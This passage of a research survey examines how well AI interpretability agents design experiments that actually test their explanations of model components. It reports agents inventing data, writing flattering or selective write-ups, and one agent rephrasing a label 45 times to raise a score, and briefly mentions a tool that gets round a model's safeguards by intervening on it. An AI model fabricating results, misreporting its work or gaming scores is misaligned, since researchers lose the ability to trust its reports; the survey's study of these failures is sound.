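| Sub-claim | Rival | Experiment | Result if the sub-claim is true | Result if the rival is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The head reads the is-x signal | It reads the token itself, which is also in the residual stream | In c, x, a, x, patch the first MLP layer's output at "a" to its output on "x" | Rises from 0.50 to 0.75 | Stays at 0.50 |
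| It reads all positions so far | It reads only the last two tokens | In c, x, a, x, patch the signal at the first token to "x" | Rises from 0.50 to 0.75 | Stays at 0.50 |
| It attends preferentially to "x" | It attends equally to all tokens | In c, x, a, x, patch only the key of the third token to "x" | Falls from 0.75 to 0.60 | Stays at 0.50 |
| It writes the running fraction | It writes the number of "x" tokens, and a later component divides by the length | In c, x, a, b, insert the head's output at the second position into the fourth | Model's answer rises from 0.25 to 0.50 | Stays at 0.25 |

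Mean-ablating the head would damage the model's answers under all of these rival explanations, so it tests none of the sub-claims. HyVE had earlier patched the first MLP layer, which is close to the experiment on the is-x signal, so the agent already had some evidence for this part of the description.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the formal term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that an experimenter cannot tell apart with the available interactions. In their example, one of two iron filings is magnetized. Looking at the filings or weighing them cannot show which one it is, but a magnet can. For the head, equal and preferential attention belong to the same class when ablation is the only available interaction.

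Human researchers leave such gaps too. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", and they attribute the result more to the field's young terminology than to unreliable findings. Still, an agent that has learned from these papers has seen many such claims.

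In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes automating the search for experiments that distinguish between competing explanations. For example, a neuron in a medical model that responds to "patient age 72" might detect age or risk factors. The proposed system would write cases that separate the two, such as a young patient with many risk factors and an elderly patient with few. These cases would show only what activates the neuron, and an intervention would be needed to show what it contributes to the answer. The proposal is a research agenda without results so far.

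The agent built by Haklay and colleagues already does part of this, since it works with competing hypotheses. Its instructions could also require it to list which hypotheses each experiment would distinguish and what result each hypothesis predicts. The test would still be incomplete, because it can only rule out hypotheses that someone has thought of. An agent that generates its own competing hypotheses may also produce ones that are easy to rule out, so it would be better for a person or a different model to write them.

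### Clauses that nobody tests

A description with several clauses can seem credible because of only one of them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) found a clear case in a method that does not use interventions to score its explanations. Anthropic researchers introduced this method, the natural language autoencoder, in 2026. One language model describes an activation in English, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The description scores better when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original.

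Šekrst and Geld imagine a description that says a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is the model deciding to soften bad news. The clause about the words identifies the state, and may be enough for the second model to rebuild the activation. The clause about softening bad news explains what the state does, but the score does not depend on whether that explanation is true. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the rebuilt activation.

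Anthropic's measurements fit this argument. The researchers deleted single claims from the descriptions and measured how much worse the rebuilt activations became. Deleting a true claim did more harm than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim on a related subject did more harm than deleting an unrelated false one. A score that measured truth would treat both kinds of false claim the same. The results were noisy, and all the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment does not directly test claims about what a state does.

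Šekrst and Geld argue that an intervention would immediately distinguish the versions, and they use an example from earlier work at Anthropic. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed an internal feature for Texas and put one for California in its place, the answer became "Sacramento". This is strong evidence because the explanation predicted a specific answer that few rival explanations would predict.

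Other interventions are less informative, so "at once" seems too optimistic. Suppose someone ablated the "sorry" state and the model apologized less. That would fit either a decision to soften bad news or a tendency to use polite words. Šekrst and Geld themselves describe a similar problem with an Anthropic experiment. Anthropic's researchers changed a description from "even numbers are rewarded" to "penalized", pushed the model's activity in the corresponding direction, and saw its choices change. They took this as evidence of an underlying belief, but Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of the instructions, or a mere disposition towards some output, would respond in the same way.

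### Asking a model for the formal hypothesis

To avoid leaving clauses untested, a language model could translate the prose explanation into a formal causal model before anyone designs an experiment. People could then inspect the translation and easily spot a missing variable. No published system seems to do this. HyVE and the agent built by Haklay and colleagues both spread the formalization across their plans and experiments instead of writing it down in one place.

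Researchers could measure how well models translate without running a neural network. They could give a model only the AgenticInterpBench notes for a circuit and ask it to write a RASP program from them. They could then make the same interventions in this program and the original one and compare the outputs. Some mismatches would come from omissions in the notes. For example, the note for the running-fraction head does not mention that the weights are equal.

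The closest existing system starts from data instead of prose. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of where an attention head attends in simple stories and asked for Python programs that reproduce the pattern from the text alone. They did this for all 1,664 heads in four models, for about $150 in total. Each program predicts only where a head attends. The head's own value and output matrices still determine what it writes, so such a program could settle the clause about preferential attention but not the one about the running fraction.

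In the first of two checks on the programs, Hayes and colleagues measured the overlap between the predicted and the real attention. They took the smaller and the larger of the two weights for each pair of tokens, then divided the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. For each head they then picked the best program from the whole collection. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 small, that program had been written for a different head. The average overlap for the best programs was 69% in GPT-2 small and 79% in the largest model.

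An explanation can reach an overlap of 69% even if one of its clauses is false. For example, on the sequence c, x, a, x, equal attention and attention three times as strong on "x" overlap by 68%, counting all four positions.

In the second, causal check, Hayes and colleagues replaced the heads' attention with the programs' predictions, starting with the best matches, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by only 16% in the best case. They also ran two comparisons similar to the rival-explanation test. In the first, replacing just 5 to 10% of the heads with programs of the wrong type raised perplexity by more than 1,000%, so the choice of program matters. In the second, they set the heads to zero instead. In one of the models, TinyLlama, this raised perplexity no more than the programs did until about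 a quarter of the heads had been replaced. For those heads, the successful replacement is weak evidence that the programs are right, because the heads barely matter.

Somani used a stricter check on small circuits, accepting a program only if it led to the right decision on every input in a finite set. Even so, the positions the accepted programs attended to overlapped with those of the original heads by only 0.69 to 0.88. Installing a program also did not guarantee that the model used it. When Somani trained a model with about 8,000 parameters further to restore its performance, the model learned to route the computation around the program. Somani could see this only by disabling the program and finding that the model still gave the right answers.

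## How often the planned test covers the whole claim

HyVE writes its validation plan before any code, so people can judge the plan separately from the results. Khan and colleagues had two computer science graduate students score 68 plans, one from each of four backbones for each of 17 components from ten benchmark tasks. A plan scored 0 (unsound) if it did not test the hypothesis, 1 (partial) if it tested it indirectly or incompletely, and 2 (sound) if it directly tested the key prediction. The researchers kept the lower of the two scores for each plan.

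The averages were 1.71 for GPT-5.4, 1.41 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.24 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 0.71 for Qwen-3-Coder, a smaller model that the researchers ran themselves. With only 17 plans per backbone, the average narrows down how many plans were sound. GPT-5.4 earned 29 of 34 possible points. It could have lost the other five points through five partial plans, or through two unsound plans and one partial one, so between 12 and 14 of its plans were sound.

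| Backbone | Average plan score (0–2) | Sound plans out of 17 | Average grounding score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.71 | 12 to 14 | 1.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.41 | 7 to 12 | 1.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.24 | 4 to 10 | 1.94 |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 0.71 | 0 to 6 | 1.41 |

Across the three stronger backbones, 23 to 36 of the 51 plans (45 to 71%) were sound. The share that tested every sub-claim is probably lower, because a plan only has to test the key prediction to count as sound. For example, HyVE's plan for the first MLP layer of the running-fraction model got full marks without testing the claim about position.

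### Good guesses, weaker tests

The last column of the table shows grounding, which is Khan and colleagues' rating of whether each hypothesis followed from what the agent had observed. A hypothesis got 2 if the observation fully supported it, 1 if the agent had added unsupported details, and 0 if it ignored or contradicted the observation. Each of the three stronger backbones had 16 fully grounded hypotheses and one partly grounded one. They lost far more points at the later step of designing a test.

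This makes sense because the agent only has to stay close to a description it has just written to produce a grounded hypothesis. A sound plan requires it to think of other explanations that would fit the same description and find an experiment that distinguishes between them.

The two columns are not quite comparable. The grounding scores come from one of the paper's authors, while each plan score is the lower of two people's ratings. Taking the lower score pulls the average down whenever the raters disagree, and they often did. That might explain most of GPT-5.4's gap of 0.23 points, but it accounts less convincingly for Claude's gap of 0.70. A well-grounded guess can also be false, because the observation behind it may be misleading.

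Qwen-3-Coder had trouble with both forming hypotheses and planning tests. Only 7 of its 17 hypotheses were fully grounded. It often started from a valid but generic observation and added specifics without evidence, such as roles for individual neurons. Each unsupported detail adds a sub-claim that the plan must cover, so the hypotheses probably account for part of its poor plan score.

Raters scored each plan against the agent's own hypothesis without considering whether the hypothesis was correct, so an agent can get a better plan score by claiming less. GPT-5.4 may have designed better experiments than the other models, or it may have written hypotheses that were easier to test, and the scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

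### What the incomplete plans leave out

Khan and colleagues give the plan to mean-ablate the running-fraction head as an example of a partial test, since it tests only whether the head is necessary in general. HyVE's instructions may encourage such plans. The prompt for the validation plan lists mean ablation, activation patching and interchange interventions among the appropriate methods, with no advice about which claims each method can test. A better prompt might therefore prevent some of the weak plans.

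Ablation can also be a good test if the prediction is specific enough. Khan and colleagues tried HyVE on a circuit for adding three numbers, A, B and C, that other researchers had found in Meta's language model Llama-3-8B. HyVE hypothesized that one head carries B to the final position. It predicted that without the head, the model would make more mistakes and its wrong answers would cluster near A + C. For 20 + 30 + 40, the wrong answers should be near 60, whereas they should be near 50 if the head carried C instead, so the prediction tests which number the head carries. However, in their summary of the test, Khan and colleagues mention only that accuracy fell and that patching restored it, not whether the wrong answers were near A + C.

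In the spam-detection task, the agent did not test its claim that the first MLP layer combines information across tokens. The model labels each word as spam or not, so that "Hi, offer, free" gives "not spam, spam, spam", and the layer detects the spam words one at a time. The agent had inferred aggregation only from strong, stable activity concentrated in a few neurons. It could easily have tested the claim by running the model on "free, offer", changing the first word to "Hi", and checking whether the layer's output at "offer" changed. The output should change if the layer combines information from earlier words, so an unchanged output would have shown the agent that its guess was wrong.

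A worse case involves a model that multiplies each number in a sequence by the sequence's length, turning 2, 4, 6 into 6, 12, 18. The first MLP layer computes the length. The agent hypothesized that this layer "applies a non-linear transformation to each token", and planned to ablate the three most active neurons and test another neuron for a causal effect. Khan and colleagues marked this plan unsound because it tests a different claim. The result would show whether those neurons matter, but not whether the transformation is non-linear or what it is applied to.

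Part of the problem is that the hypothesis, read literally, leaves little to refute, because almost any MLP layer applies a non-linear transformation at each position. The agent may have meant that the layer's output depends only on the token at that position. The agent could test that version with one patch. The model turns 2, 4 into 4, 8, so it could take the layer's output at the "2" in 2, 4 and insert it at the "2" in 2, 4, 6. The answer at that position would stay at 6 if the layer responds only to the token, and fall to 4 if the layer carries the sequence length.

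Khan and colleagues' scoring guide describes further faults. A plan is only partial if it bundles several sub-claims into one measurement, because a failure would not show which of them is wrong. It is unsound if it relies on evidence that isn't causal, or if the result it predicts would refute the hypothesis. The last fault is particularly bad because an agent that follows the plan will report support for the hypothesis when it should report a refutation. The published examples don't show how common each fault is.

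### How far to trust the ratings

The two raters worked independently, did not know which backbone had written which plan, and used written definitions with examples for each score, but they still disagreed a lot. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The version used here counts a disagreement between 1 and 2 half as much as one between 0 and 2. Kappa was 0.37 on the 68 plans. On a larger set of 110 plans from GPT-5.4 and Claude, it was 0.46, which researchers conventionally call moderate.

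The same two raters agreed well on whether the agent's final description of a component was correct, with a kappa of 0.80 on the larger set and 0.83 on the smaller one, so carelessness does not explain their disagreement about plans. They had a reference answer for each description but none for the plans. Whether a plan seems complete depends on which rival explanations the rater thinks of, and two competent people can think of different ones. Raters would probably score more consistently if they went through the hypothesis one sub-claim at a time and named a rival for each, but nobody seems to have tried this.

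Khan and colleagues write that they took the lower score to rule out this subjectivity. Doing so makes the scores stricter but doesn't really rule out the subjectivity, and it penalizes plans that people find hard to judge as well as bad plans.

Khan and colleagues also had two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, score the plans. The lower of the judges' scores agreed with the lower of the human scores at a kappa of 0.48 on the larger set and 0.44 on the smaller, about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Agreement varied more between individual pairs, and one human rater agreed with Gemini at 0.59 but with GPT-5.4 at only 0.23. Because of these results, they left plan soundness out of the benchmark's official metrics.

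When the judge models scored all the validation plans, not just the sample, they ranked the backbones in the same order as the humans did. GPT-5.4's plans averaged 1.85, Gemini's 1.13, Claude's 1.0 and Qwen-3-Coder's 0.76. GPT-5.4 was judging its own plans, but a plan kept a high score only if Gemini also gave it one.

The ratings are too noisy for small differences to mean much. Gemini leads Claude by three points in the human ratings across 17 plans, and a few borderline decisions could reverse that. The 17-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3-Coder is much less likely to be noise. The finding that many plans are incomplete also seems reliable, partly because readers can check the published cases.

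### Judging research plans in general

Researchers disagree about plans in other areas too. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched other researchers' preferences only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement with people outside the discussion rose to 68% for judgments they reported making with strong confidence.

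Even after the discussions, agreement across all confidence levels was only 49%. To build a usable benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five. This left 92 pairs, on which estimated human agreement was 77%. The same filter would probably make ratings of validation plans more reliable, but it would throw out borderline cases, and a plan that tests most of a claim is usually borderline.

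The best model on this benchmark in August 2026 was Claude Fable 5, which agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time. Every other model, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored within the range that guessing could produce. Khan and colleagues used both of those models as backbones and also used Gemini as one of their judges.

Some of the models' errors had little to do with the research. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs. A judge model that sees a hypothesis beside a validation plan could similarly reward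 the plan for repeating the hypothesis's wording. Khan and colleagues did not test for this.

Near-chance scores on *TASTE* are a reason not to let a judge model approve validation plans without a human check. They don't show that judge models are useless for this, because choosing the better of two research proposals is a vaguer task than deciding whether an experiment tests a sentence. It involves guesses about what is important and what will work. The agreement that Khan and colleagues measured was also clearly above chance.

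### A bias towards good news

Goodfire's researchers treat the invented data, flattering write-ups and overlooked bugs in their agents' work as signs that agents are "biased toward optimism". They also describe selective reporting, such as a write-up that emphasizes the one input in a hundred that shows the desired effect.

All of these happen after the agent has started the experiment, so they are not direct evidence about plans. But an agent aiming for a favorable result can also get one by planning an easy test. For example, ablating a component already known to be important is very unlikely to give an unfavorable result. A weakened plan is also harder to spot than invented data, because every number in the final report can be real.

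Goodfire attributes the bias to research having no equivalent of a software test suite. A coding agent can run the tests and keep working until they pass. A research agent has to decide for itself when an experiment is finished, whether to accept a null result, and when a result is too good to be true. Goodfire also points out that far less training data exists for running good experiments than for writing good software.

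One remedy that Goodfire likes is to give several agents the same question. They usually take different approaches, and if they all reach the same conclusion, Goodfire counts this as replication. How much this helps to test an explanation depends on the agents' plans. If five agents each ablate the running-fraction head, they will all find that it matters, but their agreement is not evidence for the claim about where it attends. It would be better to check, before the agents run their tests, that their plans together cover every sub-claim.

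### What newer models might change

The rated models are no longer current. OpenAI, for example, has moved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.2, whose system card it published in November 2026. There seem to be no human ratings of validation plans from the newer models, so the best available evidence comes from other kinds of research.

The most encouraging result comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested models on eight open-ended machine-learning problems, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent did the programming, which separated the choice of experiments from coding skill. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt on each served as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as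 this baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), reaching the same score in less than half the computing time. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

So newer models are much better at choosing experiments that raise a score, but testing an explanation is a different task. In *TasteVal*, a model whose method works can be completely wrong about why it works without lowering its score. When an agent explains a component, the explanation is all it produces, and it has no score to show that a sub-claim is false.

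Jaffe and Sherburn came closer to this harder situation by hiding the scoring function and the validation data on four of the problems and telling the models only that a hidden score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the human baseline to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. Neither drop was statistically significant with so few problems, and the human experts had worked with the score available. Even in this version, a correct answer existed and the model could build its own approximate measure of it.

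The transcripts also show habits that would matter for interpretability. The strongest human experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while the humans usually made one change at a time. Some of Goodfire's complaints may be going out of date, though. Jaffe and Sherburn's auditing model found no rule-breaking in the final submissions of the four newest models they list, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but Jaffe and Sherburn had designed the tasks and prompts to discourage it.

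Results from other sciences are mixed. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records that a biology laboratory had at a real decision point and asked what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted the earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. HyVE's backbones similarly produced grounded hypotheses but incomplete plans. Because the *LabBench* criteria came from what the laboratory had decided, an agent that proposed a different but equally good experiment would lose points. By contrast, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models produced better designs for political-economy studies than those in a leading scholar's published work, but mostly fell short in picking better questions.

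The weakness seems to come partly from habit rather than lack of knowledge. Reilly and colleagues report that one-sentence hints were enough to show that the agents had the knowledge they needed. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It then commonly wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results and listed the conditions under which it would abandon an experiment. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, though the confidence interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no improvement. HyVE's plans lack a field for a refuting result, and adding one could encourage the same behaviour with less computation.

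## Testing explanations of single neurons and features

Khan and colleagues tell HyVE that every component in its circuit matters. An agent that labels a single neuron or feature usually has no such assurance, and the explanation it tests may be only a phrase, such as "green" or "days of the week". Much recent work is on features from sparse autoencoders. These are extra networks that researchers train to rewrite one layer's activity as a combination of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once.

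There are too many features for people to label by hand, so the usual method is to show a language model the texts on which a feature is most active and have it write a label in one pass. Researchers hope agents can improve on these labels by running experiments.

### What activates a feature and what the feature does

A label like "green" can express two claims. The activation claim is that the feature is active on text about green. The effect claim is that the feature makes the model more likely to talk about green. An agent can test the activation claim just by running the target model on well-chosen inputs and measuring the feature's activity. To test the effect claim, it has to change that activity, usually by steering, which means turning the feature up or down while the model writes its answer.

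Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a feature whose label matches its activations but not its effect on the model's answer. A model asked for the colour of grass answered "Green", and two similar features, A and B, were active on the same word of the question. Both were most active on computer code about the colour green, and both directly raised the scores of green-related tokens. Suppressing feature B changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing feature A had no effect. An agent that checked only activations would approve the label "green" for both features, and would be wrong if it then concluded that feature A makes the model say "green" here.

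Feature A does have an effect, though. It connects mostly to later features that deal with hex codes, the six-character codes for colours in web pages. When the researchers asked the model for the hex value of green and suppressed feature A, the model gave the code for blue. So a claim about a feature's effect also has to specify the inputs on which the effect should appear, and one failed steering test does not rule out an effect on other inputs.

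Sometimes the text that activates a feature and the text it makes the model write are about different concepts. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on text about business competition and makes the model more likely to write about war. Neither concept describes the feature well alone, but together they suggest a feature for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

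Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labelling methods on about 12,000 features and neurons from four models. To test whether a label described a feature's effect on output, they turned the feature up and let the model continue openings such as "I think". A judge model then used the label to try to pick out the resulting text from three sets, two of which were produced with other, randomly chosen features. For one group of features in Gemma-2, a small Google model, the judge matched 49.2% of the labels based on activating texts and 56.5% of those based on the tokens a feature promotes, compared with 33% expected from guessing. The labels based on activating texts did better on a separate test of whether labels described what activates a feature. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests.

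### Two tests of GPT-4's neuron labels

In 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested both kinds of claim in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). For the activation claims, they sampled 300 labels from the 0.6% that GPT-4 had scored highest and checked whether each neuron was active on all the words that fit its label, and only on those.

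The neurons were active on 64% of the words that fit their labels, and only 50% of the words that activated them fit their labels. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

These labels had scored at least 0.8 out of 1 because the scoring method rarely tests exceptions to a label. It uses ten excerpts, five on which the neuron is most active and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron with the label "years 2000 and 2001" that is active only on "2000". An excerpt containing "2001" would expose the error, but it could only be among the five random ones. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of including one is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the label would almost always get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

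To test the effect claims, Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions on sentences such as "The year after 2023 is". They would run the model on the same sentence with "2000" in place of "2023", then insert the neuron's value from that run into the original run. If the neuron represents the year, the model should output "2001". They grouped labels into broad concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, and swapped sets of neurons together. Except for numbers, the neurons with the best labels had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones.

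Neurons selected directly by how closely their activity tracked the relevant words in the test sentences had much larger effects. Activations can therefore help predict effects, so part of the failure must come from the labels.

Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer. Changing the answer is a very high bar for one neuron among thousands, since the information may be spread over hundreds of them. An agent could instead measure how far the swap moves the logits in the predicted direction, which would detect a small contribution. It would need to compare this shift with the shift from swapping random neurons, because almost any change moves the logits a little.

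### MAIA's experiments on images

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, one of the first agents to run experiments on neurons. MAIA was built on GPT-4V and wrote Python programs to study neurons in vision models. It could look up the 15 images in a large dataset that most activated a neuron, generate new images from a description, edit existing images, and measure the neuron's response.

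MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes an experiment in which MAIA added a bow tie to a picture of a face and the neuron's response rose. This intervention is better evidence that the neuron responds to bow ties than a collection of images that happen to contain them. But because MAIA intervened only on the image, its experiments show what causes the neuron to respond, not how the neuron affects the rest of the model.

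Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 synthetic neurons out of an object detector so that they could score MAIA against known answers. Some neurons responded to one concept, such as stripes, some to either of two concepts, and some to a concept only when another was also present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges saw the true description and two candidate labels, and picked the better match. They preferred MAIA's label to that of MILAN, an earlier one-pass method, 73% of the time. Human experts with the same tools as MAIA labeled a quarter of the neurons, and the judges preferred MAIA's label to theirs 53% of the time.

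That is a clear gain over one-pass labelling, but only for claims about what activates a neuron. A synthetic neuron of this kind is a detector that isn't part of a network, so it has no downstream effects and can't be used to test labels that describe them.

One application of MAIA came closer to testing neurons' effects on the output. Rott Shaham and colleagues took an image classifier trained on dog photos in which each breed usually appeared against one particular background. MAIA examined 50 neurons and chose 22 that seemed to respond to the breed whatever the background. The researchers trained a new final layer on those 22 neurons. On photos with different backgrounds, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 83.7%, compared with 75.7% for 22 neurons chosen by a standard statistical method. MAIA's judgments about activations were evidently useful for predicting the output, although the researchers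 trained and tested the new layer themselves.

Rott Shaham and colleagues concluded that MAIA still needed human steering to avoid confirmation bias and drawing conclusions from small samples. They had tried to limit the bias by letting MAIA get image descriptions from a new instance of GPT-4V without access to the earlier experiments. Current backbone models are far better than GPT-4V, but that alone does not make an agent look for counterexamples.

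Cost was another obstacle. When *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reran MAIA with GPT-4o, labelling 100 neurons cost about $65 in one vision model and $116 in another. On the first attempt, MAIA produced no description for roughly 10 of the neurons in the first model and 20 in the second. *AnyBottle* (2026) considers MAIA impractical for a dictionary of thousands of features but affordable once a cheaper method has narrowed them down to a handful.

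### InterpAgent and its refined labels

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) introduces InterpAgent, an agent that considers several hypotheses at once about what activates a feature in a language model. For each hypothesis, InterpAgent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them through the model, and calculates seven scores. Two scores compare the feature's activity on the two sets of prompts. The other five use a language model or a text-similarity measure to rate how well the hypothesis fits the texts that activate the feature. InterpAgent then revises the hypothesis where it scored worst. If two quite different hypotheses do about equally well, it reports both.

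None of the seven scores involves changing the feature. InterpAgent can steer the feature, but this is optional and by default does not count towards the ranking. Its main results are therefore about claims about activation. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared a one-pass label with up to four refined labels for each feature and recorded which label ranked first.

| Backbone | Features | One-pass label ranked first | A refined label ranked first |
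|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando interpret this as a consistent improvement, but the comparison favors InterpAgent because it sets four refined labels against a single one-pass label. If the five labels were ranked at random, a refined label would come first 80% of the time. The results for Gemini and Claude are very close to that, and with GPT-4o mini the one-pass label won almost twice as often as the 20% expected by chance. (If some runs stopped before the fourth revision, the chance rate for refined labels would be below 80%, and the results would look somewhat better for InterpAgent.) A fairer test would compare the one-pass label with only the final refined label, on prompts that InterpAgent had not used for its revisions.

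Refinement seems to help in individual cases. The one-pass label for one feature described expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting but missed that the feature responds to informal French. All four refined labels mentioned French. The method is also noisy, since two almost identical French labels got effect sizes of 1.39 and −0.72. The negative value means the feature was less active on the prompts that should have activated it.

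In a few case studies, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando intervened on the feature. When they amplified a feature labeled as relating to Spanish language and culture, a model that had introduced itself as Michael from the University of Iowa instead introduced itself as Carlos, who was going to study in Costa Rica. This supports a claim about the feature's effect, because the output changed in the direction one would expect from the label. In another case, suppressing a feature weakened the model's refusal of a dangerous request but did not change its refusal of an unrelated illicit request or its answers to harmless questions. These controls make the second test better, because steering that disrupted the model in general would probably have changed those responses too. But there are too few such cases to show how often InterpAgent's labels correctly describe the features' effects.

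InterpAgent can also search for features, but a search by activation can miss some that the model uses. Other researchers had identified four neurons that help a small model close quotation marks. InterpAgent searched for neurons whose activity differed between prompts with single and double quotation marks, and found two of the four. It missed one because that neuron responds to both kinds of quotation mark. The other missing neuron works on activity that the search did not measure.

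### When the score ignores effects

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne describe giving their agent a steering tool to find features whose effects matter more than their inputs, but the agent rarely used it. They scored labels mainly by detection, in which a language model uses the label to predict which sentences activate the feature, and by fuzzing, in which it predicts which tokens do. Learning more about a feature's effects does not necessarily improve either score.

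They ran the agent on features from Gemma-2-2B, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent's underlying model. They compared it with Delphi, a widely used one-pass method, and with human interpretability researchers who could test prompts and steer the model. The averages below include a third score, based on text similarity.

| Labels by | Detection | Fuzzing | Average of three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
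| Delphi (one pass) | 85.1% | 78.8% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 67.6% |

On these 27 features, the agent did no better than one-pass labelling, although it cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. It did correct some individual errors. For instance, Delphi attributed one feature to the word "on", while the agent found that the feature responds to nouns related to television.

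The experts' low scores probably reflect the scoring method more than the quality of their labels. One expert wrote that feature 11 anticipates a next token related to applications, which is a claim about the feature's effect, and scored 55% on detection. Delphi described the texts that activate the feature and scored 85.5%. Experts also added qualifications to cover weaker activations, which the scoring model had trouble applying. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged the experts' labels to be better by their own criteria, so their judgment is not independent, but the example of feature 11 is convincing.

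They estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are better explained by their effects, and that all the automated methods described these wrongly. As they revised the agent's instructions to raise its scores, its labels became more like Delphi's. In one run, the agent made 45 attempts at rephrasing a label to gain 2% and ran no further experiments.

Adding the steering test used by Gur-Arieh and colleagues to the score would at least give the agent a reason to use its tool. But the agent could game that test too, for example by adding a list of promoted tokens to every label, so someone would still need to read the labels.

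### Reading effects from a graph

Steering every feature on every relevant prompt takes a lot of compute, but an agent can get some information about effects from an attribution graph instead. The graph shows which features were active on a prompt and estimates how strongly each one directly affected later features and the output. *Circuit Tracing* explains that researchers calculate the graph in a replacement model, in which more interpretable components approximate the original MLP layers. Each connection is therefore a prediction about the original model. The software library *circuit-tracer* has a separate function for interventions, which sets features to chosen values and shows how the output changes.

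In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues (2026) built a group of agents that answer questions about a model by following connections through such a graph. A user can ask, for example, whether a prediction depends on spurious features. The agents can also use tools specific to each task, including steering. Tan and colleagues tested the system on finding spurious features, uncovering knowledge that a model had been trained to hide, and getting round a model's safeguards by intervening on it. The system matched or beat task-specific methods that did not use the graph.

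The last task gives the most direct evidence about effects, because the agents succeed only if the intervention changes what the model does. They could answer a question about spurious features from the graph alone. The results don't measure the gain over one-pass labelling, because Circuit Oracle answers questions about behaviour and was not compared with one-pass labels.

Anthropic's researchers measured more directly how much connections help. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely they were to have this effect. A score of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and guessing would give 0.5. Opus scored 0.457, barely better than guessing, when it saw only the texts that activated each feature.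 The score improved to 0.381 when Opus also saw the later features that each one connects to, and to 0.355 when it saw the tokens each one promotes as well.

Ten groups is a small sample, and the researchers had chosen features that were hard to tell apart. But even with all this information, Opus scored closer to guessing than to a perfect score, so an agent should use the connections to choose which features to steer, but still steer them.

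Newer agents still have more trouble with a feature's effects than with what activates it. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tested ten agent configurations on 20 tasks with features from sparse autoencoders. The agents came close to the expert baseline at finding features whose activity distinguished one concept from another, but fell well short of it at causal steering. Agents succeeded by testing their hypotheses rigorously, designing informative counterexamples and interpreting the results accurately, not by exploring more.

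## Whether the code carries out the plan

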